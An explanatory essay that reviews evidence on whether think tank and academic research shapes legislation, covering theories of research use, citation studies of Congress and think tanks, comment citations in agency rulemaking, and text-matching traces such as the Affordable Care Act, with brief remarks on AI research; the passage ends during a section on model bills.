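# Does think tank and academic research change legislation? The evidence, and the case of AI policy

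## What would it mean for research to change a law?

Legislators do little research themselves. They get it from staff, government agencies, lobbyists and academics, and from think tanks, which are organisations outside government that produce policy research and try to get it used. Social scientists have studied since the 1970s whether this research changes the laws that legislatures pass. Most of their studies come from the United States, and most cover subjects like health, education and the federal budget. Legislatures took up artificial intelligence (AI) much later, so anyone asking whether AI research reaches lawmakers has to rely on those older studies.

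The claim that a report "changed the law" is ambiguous. The report may have supplied the wording of a clause, or a senator may have quoted it in support of a clause she would have voted for anyway. The report's publisher will probably claim success in both cases.

### Think tanks and their neighbours

Scholars do not agree on a definition. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, reserves the term for independent nonprofit bodies that represent no interest group and live by their expertise and ideas. On that definition he counted 306 in the United States in 1996, against fewer than 70 in 1970. McGann (2016), in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, also admits bodies with ties to a party, a university or a government, because a strict test of independence would leave some countries with no think tanks at all. (It would also shut out RAND, which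 lives almost wholly on government contracts and which most people would name if asked for an example.)

The label "think tank" covers very different organizations. Some are "universities without students", whose scholars write book-length studies. Others do commissioned research for government agencies. Advocacy think tanks mostly repackage existing research to push a position. Rich found that well over half of newer American think tanks had an identifiable ideology, usually conservative.

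Universities employ many of the same sort of people as think tanks but reward them differently. Academics get promoted for work that other academics admire and can move on once the article is out, while think tank researchers have to get noticed by people in power. Rich offers a crude measure from early 2002, when Congress was about to renew the 1996 welfare law. In four months, the *Washington Post* referred to four think tanks twelve times on welfare, and to four universities with well-known welfare scholars twice.

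Lobbyists speak for a client or a membership. AARP, the American association for older people, also produces research, but legislators listen to it because it has millions of members. A think tank has no voters behind it, so it depends on its credibility. American tax law also distinguishes research from lobbying. Most think tanks are charities, and the IRS's *Lobbying* (2023) warns that a charity loses its tax exemption if attempts to influence legislation become a substantial part of its work. Nonpartisan analysis does not count towards that limit, as the Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* explains. The limit may reduce think tanks' influence. Carol Weiss, the Harvard scholar who did most to found the study of research use, told a class that politicians would sooner listen to lobbyists than to researchers (notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's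 *Evaluation's Impact*). She said that politicians know a lobbyist's bias and know that a lobbyist who misinforms them loses all credibility, and that lobbyists tell them exactly how a bill should change.

Legislatures also employ their own researchers. Congress has the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office. The Carnegie Commission's *Science, Technology, and Congress* (1991) also listed the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. Congressional Research Service staff work only for members and committees, in confidence, at every stage of a bill. They answer questions that congressional offices ask, whereas a think tank usually has to persuade an office that a question needs answering. Think tanks and Congress's research bodies are not entirely separate, however. According to Rich, scholars at the Brookings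 Institution, one of the oldest think tanks, designed the Congressional Budget Office and helped get it established, and the Brookings economist Alice Rivlin became its first director.

### Where research can enter

A bill in Congress passes through a series of stages, and research can enter at any of them.

Legislators have to notice a problem before anyone writes a bill. At this stage, research mostly describes what is happening, such as a trend in pay or a fall in the number of new businesses. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, starts from the fact that there is never enough time or money to address every problem, and asks why some ideas reach the agenda but never become policy.

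Next, members and committee staff draft the text, and research can supply the law's mechanisms. Posner and Conlan, in *The Politics of Expertise*, give the example of the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990. Experts had studied the results of an earlier deficit law, Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, and used what they learned to devise caps on annual spending and a rule that Congress must pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

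The committee then holds hearings, where witnesses testify and take questions. The committee picks the witnesses, so a researcher's appearance shows that somebody wanted those views on the record, possibly because that person already agreed with them. After the hearings, the committee writes a report explaining its bill or inquiry, and a researcher's finding can become the committee's own official finding there. These reports can now be studied in bulk. *Partisan Knowledge Claims in Congressional Oversight*, by Kenneth Lowande and Mark Weiss, uses a language model to extract findings, evaluations, predictions and recommendations from the reports of sixteen Congresses.

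Amendments follow, often in a hurry, so people who can supply replacement wording the same day have an advantage. By the time of the vote, most members have a position, and research mainly supplies lines for speeches. Once the bill becomes law, an agency often has to turn it into detailed rules. It publishes a proposed rule and invites written comments from anyone, including researchers. This stage gets less attention than the vote, but it may be the most open to research, because agency officials seem to read more of it than politicians do. According to notes from Weiss's class, legislators read for about ten minutes a day, mostly press items picked by their staff.

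### Kinds of use

Scholars classify uses of research by what people do with the research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out the usual categories, and Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) includes interviews with mental health officials that illustrate them.

Instrumental use means using research to make a specific decision. One federal official told Weiss that evaluations had shown that aftercare was vital in treating alcoholics, and that hospitals now had to provide it to gain accreditation. The National Research Council's purest example is the census, whose results are used in a formula to allocate seats in the House of Representatives. The council considers such cases rare. In 2011, programmes that had to show evidence of their effectiveness received about $1.2 billion of a $670 billion civilian discretionary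 budget, or under 0.2%.

Conceptual use means that research changes how someone understands a problem. A psychiatrist in Weiss's study had read an article in *Science* on diagnosis and come to see that a psychiatric label sometimes harms the patient. The psychiatrist did not connect this to any particular decision.

Symbolic use means using research to justify a decision already made. Another official, describing what happens when there is a position to push, said: "I am going to scurry around and find all the articles for it." (Some authors call this tactical use and keep "symbolic" for research that an agency commissions for show, or to buy time.)

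The National Research Council argues that even symbolic use can have influence, because once one side argues from evidence, the other side finds it harder to ignore, and over the years the debate may come to depend more on it. That is plausible but hard to test, and it would not change a law that was going to pass anyway. The categories also overlap in practice. The official who scurried for articles had begun the same answer by describing a search of the research before taking any position. Other uses fit none of the categories well. In the interviews behind the William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use*, state legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin described using research to prepare questions, sometimes to embarrass an opponent, and to build a reputation among colleagues for knowing the subject.

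### Weiss: ideas that creep

Weiss and two colleagues asked 155 people in senior posts at federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research to make decisions. Eleven per cent said never, 22% said not consciously, and 10% said yes but could not describe how. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7% could point to anything specific.

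Weiss thought the question behind those figures was wrong, so they may not show that officials ignore research. First, officials absorb research along with newspapers, colleagues' talk and their own experience, and afterwards cannot say where an idea came from. She called this knowledge creep. Second, many officials denied that they made decisions at all. They advised, drafted, conferred and revised, while other offices, other levels of government and the legislature also had a say. Policy built up in small steps, with no single moment when anyone could apply a study. In trial interviews, the word "decision" caused so much discomfort that the team cut it from most of the questionnaire.

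Weiss argued that research is used directly in a decision only when several conditions hold at once. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article, lists them: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends on information, and clear findings that fit the case, arrive in time and do not conflict with strong political interests. Far more often, she argued, research works by "enlightenment", as its concepts slowly spread among officials and the informed public and change what they regard as a problem. Oversimplified and mistaken ideas also spread this way, which she suggested calling "endarkenment".

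Her later work on DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs, shows how slow the process can be. Randomised evaluations found that pupils who took it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Congress kept passing yearly resolutions in its favour, and schools kept running it, partly because they liked the bond between children and police. About eight years after the first evaluations, many of the districts she studied had cut it back or dropped it. By then teenage drug use no longer looked like a crisis either, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the research.

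Nearly all of this concerns agencies and school districts. The theory, though the best known in the field, has less support in legislatures. For *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989), Weiss interviewed committee staff and found that they knew plenty of analysis and used it mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular issues, but she saw little sign of anyone using it to rethink a problem. *Use of research evidence in legislatures* (Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies and found that symbolic or tactical use was the most common kind. New ideas may still reach legislators indirectly, through agencies and the press, and interviews would probably miss that.

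### Caplan and Kingdon: distance and timing

Nathan Caplan argued that policymakers rarely use research directly because they and researchers form "two communities" with separate languages, values and rewards. Researchers add complications and resist giving a final answer, while politicians want a plain lesson they can act on. The obvious remedies seem to be translating the research, hiring go-betweens and arranging meetings.

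The thesis has not held up well as an explanation. The National Research Council notes that it produces a long list of obstacles on both sides but no way to tell which ones matter. In *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, Newman, Cherney and Head surveyed more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and interviewed 126 public servants. They found varying degrees of contact with academia, not the gulf the theory predicts. The thesis also has trouble explaining think tanks, which exist to close the gap with short, timely, readable work. If distance were the whole problem, their findings should pass easily into law. But in the 2002 welfare debate, Rich describes rival institutes publishing rival studies, from which any legislator could pick one that suited them.

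The political scientist John Kingdon emphasized timing. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 according to SuperSummary's guide to the book, describes problems, policies and politics as three streams that run more or less independently. Problems get noticed through a crisis or new figures. Policies are proposals that specialists, many of them researchers, work on for years whether or not anyone is asking for them. Politics is elections, public mood and who holds office. Occasionally the streams meet and a "policy window" opens briefly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often moves on before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand, and that most windows close before anyone uses them.

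If Kingdon is right, a research organisation can do little to open a policy window, but it can have a draft ready when one opens. We would then expect research to affect what a law contains more than whether it passes. A report's appearance shortly before a law would also be weak evidence that the report influenced it, since the scandal or election that opened the window may have led to both.

Rich disputes one part of Kingdon's account, which kept specialists apart from politicians and treated researchers as peripheral to the final fights over a bill. Rich argues that by 2002 many experts were holding press conferences, testifying and even brokering compromises. He is surely right that they had joined these fights, but the amount of press coverage they received doesn't show whether they changed any votes.

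### Four steps to "the report changed the law"

Suppose a think tank recommends a measure in March and the legislature enacts it in October. To say that the report changed the law is to say four things:

1. The research was available before the legislators settled the text.
2. A lawmaker, or someone who drafts or advises for one, met it.
3. The law matches it.
4. The law would have differed without it.

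Landry and colleagues (2001) had already argued in *Climbing the Ladder* that research use should be treated as a process with many stages. The last item on the present list, the counterfactual, is the hard one. The first three items can all be true and the fourth false if the staff had planned the measure before they opened the report, or if a lobbyist had brought them the same idea. Weiss remarked that direct use is rare, and rarer still if it counts only when the research changed the decision.

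The list can also miss real influence. If research works by creep, a law may exist because of an idea that researchers circulated ten years earlier, even if the lawmaker never saw the report and the law shares none of its words. A strict test favours instrumental use because that kind of use leaves evidence.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps between research and law. Publication dates show whether the research was available. Citations in hearing records and policy documents, which databases now collect by the million, suggest that someone came across it, or at least another document that cited it. Researchers can also ask people directly in interviews and surveys, though Garcia, reviewing five decades of work on American education policy, found that very few studies had questioned politicians and most had questioned professional staff. Studies of the revolving door, the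 movement of people between research organisations, government and lobbying, trace another route, because researchers who take government jobs bring their ideas with them. Text matching compares a report's wording with a bill's, and an adoption count gives the share of a report's recommendations that later became policy. Both show how closely the law matches the report, but not why.

A field experiment is the strongest tool for estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the research. *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation* describes an experiment with 80 congressional offices. Organisers arranged meetings with researchers for half of them, sent the rest little more than follow-up material by email, and compared how often each group's legislative documents cited social science. Such a trial can show how contact with researchers affects the language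 of bills, but not how one report affected one law, because no one can observe the same legislature without the report. For a single law, the nearest substitute is process tracing, which means working out what evidence each link in the supposed chain should have left, such as a dated draft or a staff memo, and then looking for it.

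## How often do lawmakers cite research, and does a citation show influence?

Citations are the easiest trace of research to count, because committee reports and witness statements often list their sources and a researcher can tally them without interviewing anyone. Most recent tallies rely on Overton, a database launched in 2019. It collects policy documents, meaning the reports, hearing records, guidelines and papers that governments, international bodies and think tanks publish. It also records which research papers and other policy documents each one cites.

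### How the counting works

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Overton matches references in policy documents to their sources. Its software scans a document for anything that looks like a reference and extracts details such as the title and year. It searches for these in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and if it finds a match it stores the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journal articles now have. Researchers then use the DOI to find the paper in a bibliographic database such as Dimensions or the Web of Science, which lists its field, its date and how often other scholars have cited it. When one policy document refers to another, the software searches Overton's own collection instead, so a committee's reference to a think tank report counts only if Overton holds that report.

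In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) searched the references of the 2.7 million policy documents that Overton held in June 2020 for 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019. The documents had cited 3.9% of the publications. The share cited ranged from 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities to 0.6% in the physical sciences and engineering, and was 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. The documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019, so recent work will have few policy citations even if officials are reading it.

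Most people who publish in academic journals are not writing for officials, so the 3.9% figure is a poor guide to how likely research written for them is to be cited. Public administration researchers often do write for officials. Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann's *Does public policy and administration research influence governance?* (2025) examined 41 journals in the field and found that the share of articles with a policy citation peaked at 45% in 2005 and has fallen since. They think the most likely cause is that the journals now publish many more articles, some of them only for other academics, though newer work may also need longer to reach officials.

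Murat and colleagues found that 7.7% of the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025 cited any scholarly work. The share was 4.7% for government documents, which make up about 86% of the collection, and 31.0% for think tank documents. The government figure could mean that officials seldom consult research, or that they consult it but leave it out of the published text. The data cannot separate these explanations. Haunschild and colleagues suggest that government writers rely on earlier government reports and prefer a text without academic references because it is easier to read.

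These percentages also depend on which documents Overton collects. In June 2020, about 14.5% of its documents cited a paper, roughly twice the share five years later. Over that time the collection grew more than sixfold, and the growth seems to have brought in many government documents with no references, so officials probably did not halve their use of research. A trend across all of Overton may therefore mainly reflect changes in what it collects.

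### Party control and citations in Congress

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang linked references in congressional committee and think tank documents to papers in the Dimensions database. They used 49,345 committee documents, covering every committee report since 1995 and every hearing record since 2001, and 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The estimated share of documents that cite at least one scientific paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020, with the steepest rise among think tanks.

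They then asked whether the party in charge of a committee affects whether its documents cite science. Using fixed effects for committee and year, they compared each committee with itself under the other party and accounted for changes that affected all committees in the same year. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. The gap appeared in 20 of 23 scientific fields and 15 of 17 policy areas. The gap between think tanks was much larger, with documents from left-leaning ones more than five times as likely to cite science as documents from right-leaning ones.

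In a second test, Furnas and colleagues tracked 80 committees over 13 Congresses. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in committees that switched party with the change over the same period in committees that did not. After a switch from Republican to Democratic control, a committee's documents contained on average 196 more citations to science over the next two-year term. The researchers found no similar rise in the terms before a switch, so the increase was not just the continuation of an earlier trend.

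That is better evidence than the simple comparison, but it rests on fewer events than there are committees, because all the committees in a chamber change hands together. In those years, Democrats took the House from Republicans only twice, in 2007 and 2019. The estimate could also include the effects of anything else that happened in Washington at those times.

The gap between the parties was widest in records of committee meetings, which consist mostly of hearing transcripts and statements that witnesses prepared in advance. Witnesses, rather than lawmakers or their staff, must have written many of the citations in those records, so part of the gap might come from whom each party invites. In a preliminary check, Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans rely more on witnesses from outside universities and research bodies, which counts against that idea. Still, a citation in a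 witness's statement shows at most that a committee wanted to hear from the witness.

Democrats cited more science even when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles, one from each side, which suggests that the gap isn't just due to the parties working on different subjects. The researchers also tested whether Republicans might cite less because they use more of their hearings to send messages and fewer to gather information, but the gap was no different on highly politicised issues. American scientists are mostly Democrats and may still choose questions that interest Democratic politicians, which would give Democrats more to cite. Trust may matter too, since the same researchers' survey of political professionals found that Republicans trusted scientists less.

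The research available to a committee hardly changes in the weeks around an election, but the number of citations changes a lot when control switches parties. Political control therefore seems to determine how much research enters the record. This is consistent with symbolic use, but also with one party looking for research more often and learning from it.

### Papers that both parties cite

The two parties seldom cite the same studies, which may suggest that research doesn't settle their arguments. Furnas and colleagues found that only 5% to 6% of the papers cited in these documents were cited by both sides.

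That number means little on its own, because a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each party, and most papers have very few. So the researchers calculated how much overlap chance would produce. They shuffled the party labels at random, keeping the number of citations each paper had received and each party had made, and counted how many papers ended up with both labels. Chance would have given 12% to 13%, more than twice the real figure. When they dropped the papers with only one citation, the overlap rose but stayed well below what chance would produce.

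Furnas and Wang (2026) followed up a year later with *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, which examined the papers cited by both sides and reported an overlap of 6.7%.

| What the researchers counted | Papers cited by both sides | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All cited papers (Furnas and colleagues) | 5–6% | 12–13% |
| Papers with two or more citations, committees only (Furnas and colleagues) | 31.1% | 58.7% |
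| Papers with two or more citations, think tanks only (Furnas and colleagues) | 20.5% | 50.6% |
| Committees and think tanks pooled (Furnas and Wang) | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The two headline figures come from largely the same data, and neither article explains why they differ. Furnas and Wang pooled committees with think tanks, but pooling lowered their figure, so it does not explain a higher one. Separately, 14.9% of the papers cited by committees and 7.4% of those cited by think tanks had citations from both sides. Pooling lowers the share because papers cited by both committees and think tanks are disproportionately bipartisan and are counted only once. The two articles probably also differ in which papers they included. The difference matters little for the conclusion, because the headline overlap in both articles is a little under half of what chance would produce.

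The left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each published a document on the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. Both cited real research on real effects of the policy, but the Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but research on jobs.

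Democratic and Republican committees both often cited prominent work. Furnas and colleagues counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers that only Democratic committees cited, 48% were hits, compared with 44% for Republican committees. That difference is real, but it is small compared with how far both rates exceed the 5% expected of papers overall.

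Furnas and colleagues conclude that politicians and ideological think tanks are not weighing all the relevant evidence. That may be too strong, since a committee's staff could have read both sets of minimum wage papers and cited only those that supported their position. The published document would look the same either way. The overlap does show that citing a study seldom obliges the other side to engage with it. This counts against the National Research Council's hope that arguing from evidence will lead opponents to do the same.

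Furnas and Wang found that bipartisan papers, meaning those cited by both parties, received about 63 times as many scholarly citations as the average paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers cited by only one party. Bipartisan papers were also older and less likely to be preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. These differences remained when the researchers compared papers on nearly the same topic. Think tank documents that cited bipartisan papers received about 37% more citations from other policy documents, after adjusting for the think tank, year, topic and number of references. The researchers say this is a correlation, and a careful, well-connected author might both cite bipartisan papers and write widely cited reports.

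Shared papers are concentrated in subjects such as taxation, health insurance costs and drug prices, and are rare on environmental governance, race and gender. In computer science, the overlap is only 20% to 25% of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics. This may be a bad sign for technical research on AI, much of which is recent and circulates as preprints, although the data end before Congress began to focus seriously on AI.

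### Think tanks as suppliers

Government documents also cite other policy documents, including those from think tanks. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, examined 81,163 policy documents cited by 105 American federal, state and city bodies. Among the cited documents that themselves cited at least one scientific paper, think tanks were the most common source, ahead of other government bodies and intergovernmental organisations. Government bodies mostly cited one another when the cited documents contained no scientific citations. The pattern held over time and across policy areas and was especially strong in Congress.

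Kim and colleagues call think tanks the dominant outside suppliers of science-based policy knowledge to government, but their comparison covers only three kinds of publisher and leaves out committees' direct citations of journal articles. They count a document as "science-based" if it has at least one scientific reference. Their category of think tank is also broad, close to McGann's, and includes RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body whose working papers are largely written by university economists. Some of what the study counts as think tank influence is therefore academic research that reached government through another publisher. The finding is still useful for deciding where to publish, because it suggests that officials find research more readily in reports than in journals.

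Kim and colleagues found that committees in both chambers were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and right-leaning ones under Republican control. They modelled whether a committee document cited a left-leaning, right-leaning or non-ideological think tank, using about 33,000 documents from the House and 16,000 from the Senate. House Democrats also avoided right-leaning sources.

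Think tanks also favor their own side when they cite each other. Left-leaning ones cite each other about ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cite each other a little more than twice as often as they cite left-leaning ones. These ratios depend partly on how much each side publishes, but the share of citations that stay within a side has been growing on the left and not on the right.

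When one document cites another and both cite scientific papers, the two documents are less likely to come from the same political side, and less likely still if the papers are famous. In these cases, left and right both cite non-ideological bodies more, but they don't cite each other much more. Kim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether good science makes citation less partisan or whether less contentious subjects attract both more research and more neutral think tanks.

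In *Getting the message across*, Joshua Lerner (2018) studied an older, spoken kind of citation, using mentions of think tanks in congressional floor speeches and appearances by their experts at committee hearings. The dissertation behind the article, *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner, 2017), describes the method at greater length. To measure each think tank's ideology independently of who cited it, Lerner used its board members' political donations. Donors who gave to similar candidates got similar scores, and each think tank's score was the average for its board. This worked for 133 think tanks, although Lerner could identify only about 65% of the board members.

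Members of Congress mentioned more extreme think tanks more often in floor speeches, while committees invited more moderate ones to testify more often. Lerner had predicted this because the two acts carry different risks for members. Naming a friendly think tank in a speech signals a position at little risk. A witness has to answer questions in public and look like an expert, so inviting a partisan one is riskier for a committee.

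If that is right, two counts of "influence in Congress" can rank the same organisations in nearly opposite orders. A think tank that collects its mentions in floor speeches and sends them to its donors may mostly be showing how useful it is for making a point. Its invitations to testify would be better evidence that someone wanted to learn from it, though even here the committee picks the witness. (Lerner's list came from a guide to think tanks and included only those that had already received mentions in Congress. Think tanks that Congress ignores entirely are missing, and they might have shown whether extremeness helps an organisation get noticed in the first place.)

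### Cited and then overruled

Finding out whether cited research is also influential requires comparing the citations with the final text. The best data for this come from federal agencies. When an agency issues a final rule after public comment, it also publishes a discussion of the comments. The draft and final rules are both public, so any change is visible.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did so without an accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

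The Supreme Court reads the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs rulemaking, as giving agencies a procedural duty to consider and respond to comments. An agency that ignores a serious objection risks having a court strike down the rule, so it most needs to mention the objections it plans to reject. A citation in a rulemaking can therefore be a sign that the agency rejected the commenter's argument.

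The remaining third doesn't prove influence either. A dozen commenters may have asked for the same change, or the agency may have decided on it before reading any of the comments. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on proposed rules, checks wording more closely. It used a language model to sort 1,000 cases in which a comment could be matched to a provision of the draft rule and the corresponding provision of the final rule. In 13.8% of cases, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the draft. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the concern in its own words. It rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and in the rest the comment and the final rule shared a topic but nothing suggested influence.

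A human annotator confirmed about 80% of the cases of borrowed phrasing, so the true figure may be nearer 11%. The two categories that suggest influence add up to about 30%, close to the one-third that Love found. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because Love counted agency citations, while *DOCKET* counted matched passages whether or not the agency had cited the comment.

It is unclear how far this applies to legislatures. Public comments come from companies, advocates and private citizens as well as researchers. Agencies also have to mention material that did not influence them, whereas no court makes a congressional committee respond to the research it receives. A committee chooses which studies to cite, so its citations are a better sign that someone found the research useful. But it can also leave out every study that points the other way.

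The timing of committee documents also makes citations hard to interpret. A hearing usually comes before the committee settles its text, so research cited there could in principle have shaped the bill. The report on a bill normally comes after the committee has voted on it, and explains and defends the result. An Overton count treats a study in the report's footnotes the same whether it guided the drafters months earlier or an aide found it the week before publication.

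### Why writers mention papers

Another way to judge citations is to read them in context. One team sampled 885 mentions of scholarly papers from Altmetric, an older service that also tracks policy documents, taking up to five from each publisher. They discarded 29%, including mentions with dead links and mentions in "policy documents" that were actually doctoral theses or conference proceedings. For the rest, coders recorded which part of the paper the document used, where in the document the mention appeared, and what purpose it seemed to serve.

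The most common purpose of a mention, at 41%, was to support an argument, mostly by simply listing relevant work behind a claim. About 21% acknowledged the source of something, such as a figure, and 18% gave background or pointed to further reading. Only 7.5% made the paper part of the document's own substance, for example as the basis for a new conclusion or as material for a review. Another 11% had no purpose to classify because the paper appeared only in the reference list. Fewer than 4% of the mentions were in the section setting out results and proposed measures.

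The team found that most mentions used the content of the paper, often in an important part of the document, and took this as a sign that such mentions can reflect the impact of research on policy. The finding shows that the documents' writers had usually engaged with what they cited, but not that the research changed their minds. An official may cite a paper to support a position they already held, while an honest analyst may cite it because it persuaded them, and coders who see only the finished document cannot tell which happened. The percentages are also rough, because a publisher with thousands of mentions counted no more than one with five.

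Newson and colleagues (2018) read 86 New South Wales government documents on childhood obesity and traced the research they cited. In some, it was clear from the text what a paper had contributed. In others, the researchers could say only that the writer had cited a paper to make the argument credible, and some citations supported remarks that had no bearing on the policy. The researchers did not think citation was enough to show influence.

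Still, a citation beside a particular provision, in a document that predates the final text, is decent evidence that someone involved in drafting had the research. Having it is the second of the four steps from report to law, and such a citation is sometimes the best available evidence of that step. The total number of citations to a report is much weaker evidence, because it also counts citations included as background or for appearance.

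### Influence without a footnote

Citation counts also miss a great deal, partly for technical reasons. Overton holds relatively little from before 2009, and 40% of its documents come from the United States. Murat and colleagues found that 67% of its documents are in English, and that these supply 83% of the scholarly references. Part of that imbalance comes from the software, which works best on Western reference styles and less well on papers without a DOI, including many in local journals. Japan is among the countries with the most documents in Overton, but its documents show few references. Differences in citation counts between governments could therefore easily reflect how they format references rather than how much research they use.

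Even within one country, the number of publications found to have policy citations depends on the database. Maleki and Holmberg (2022) looked up nearly 19,000 social science publications by researchers at Finnish institutions. Overton had policy citations for about 39% of them and Altmetric for about 9%, and only about 5% had policy citations in both. A university that used only Altmetric would have missed most of its publications with policy citations.

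These problems affect the studies of Congress less, because those studies cover a full set of committee documents in one language. Furnas and Wang matched 94.6% of the congressional references to Dimensions, but that figure covers only references for which Overton had already found a DOI. Research on AI is likely to be missed at that earlier step more often than research on health, because much of it appears in conference proceedings, as preprints or as reports on an organisation's own website. In Fang and colleagues' data, policy documents had cited only about 0.4% of conference papers, compared with 4.4% of journal articles. Some of that gap must reflect officials' lack of interest in technical papers, and some may come from failed matching. A low count for AI research should therefore carry little weight unless someone has also searched by hand.

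The larger gap is that much influence never produces a citation. Statutes have no footnotes, and Congressional Research Service staff advise members in confidence. An aide who takes an idea from a briefing has no reason to record its source, and a committee that borrows from an unpopular institute has good reason to leave the institute's name out. The officials Weiss described could not have cited their sources because they absorbed ideas without remembering where they came from. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their citation network does not capture influence through lobbying, private briefings, media coverage or the movement of staff.

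The political scientist E.J. Fagan, who has written a book on partisan think tanks, thinks some of these organisations influence policy mainly by working directly with policymakers. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, Fagan said that some very important think tanks have YouTube videos with about a thousand views. They don't need the audience, because they see their most effective role as acting as "surrogate staff for policymakers". Staff work isn't cited, so Overton would rank an institute that drafts a clause over the phone with a committee aide below one whose reports fill the committee's reference list, even though the first may have far more effect on the law.

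## Can a law be traced back to a report?

An institute that drafts a clause over the phone won't be cited, but its wording may still end up in the statute, where researchers can search for it. They can also count how many of a report's recommendations became policy, or reconstruct the history of a single law from drafts, emails and interviews. Only the last method tries to establish whether the report made a difference.

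### How text matching works

Researchers use the term "text reuse" for passages in two documents that match closely enough to suggest that one was copied or adapted from the other. Comparing whole documents works badly for laws, because a 900-page act may take only one page from an earlier bill. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) therefore uses local sequence alignment, a method from genetics that finds the best-matching stretch of two texts and ignores the rest.

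Their program compares two texts character by character and keeps a running score. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatch subtracts 1. The program can skip extra words in either text, but it subtracts 5 points for starting a skip and 0.5 for each character skipped. The score never falls below zero, so a match can begin anywhere in either text.

Suppose a failed bill says "an employer shall provide break time" and the law says "an employer shall provide reasonable break time". The 36 characters they share, counting spaces, score 72 points. Skipping "reasonable" and the space after it subtracts 5 points plus 0.5 for each of the 11 characters, which leaves 61.5. Stopping before "reasonable" would score only 52, so the program makes the skip. If the drafters had inserted more than 30 characters there, the skip would have subtracted more than the 20 points that "break time" adds,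 and the program would have reported only the first part.

A score of 61.5 is far too low to count. Wilkerson and colleagues required more than 1,046, which takes at least 523 matching characters, or about a paragraph. To set that threshold, three people read 3,400 matches involving the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and marked those where both texts gave someone the same legal power or duty. They marked only about 16%. The largest group of matches was boilerplate, such as clauses that set up a commission or require a report. In tests with this threshold, the method kept 97% of the matches the readers had marked, but about a third of the matches it kept were wrong. The team then improved its filter for boilerplate but still lists false positives as a concern.

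### Where the Affordable Care Act came from

The official history of the Affordable Care Act is short because the Senate inserted the act's text into a six-page House bill about mortgages for members of the armed forces. Wilkerson and colleagues compared the final law with the other bills of that Congress that came out before the Senate passed it in December 2009. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched parts of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Republicans sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, although every Republican opposed the act.

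Unsurprisingly, many of the matches were with the committees' own drafts of the reform, but others were with separate bills. The section on break time for nursing mothers matched two identical bills from Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney, and Maloney confirms on her website that the provision came from them. This case is convincing because a statement from someone involved supports the match in wording.

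These links connect bills to other bills, and the study could not have traced the law's best-known think tank idea to its source. That idea, a requirement that individuals buy health insurance, was in Republican bills in 1993. Mitt Romney, who signed a state version as governor of Massachusetts, said he got it from Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The study searched bills from 2009 and 2010, so it would have missed the 1993 bills. Even a longer search might have failed, because people can pass an idea along for twenty years without keeping any of its original words.

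Lerner compared testimony at congressional hearings with the wording of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, and later of other major financial laws, to see which witnesses' language appeared in the statutes. But witnesses often comment on a draft that is already circulating and may repeat its phrases, so the dates of the drafts matter as much as the matching language.

### Model bills

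A model bill, a draft law that an outside group offers to legislators, is much easier to trace than a report because it is already in legal language. The best-known American source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where state legislators and companies write them together.

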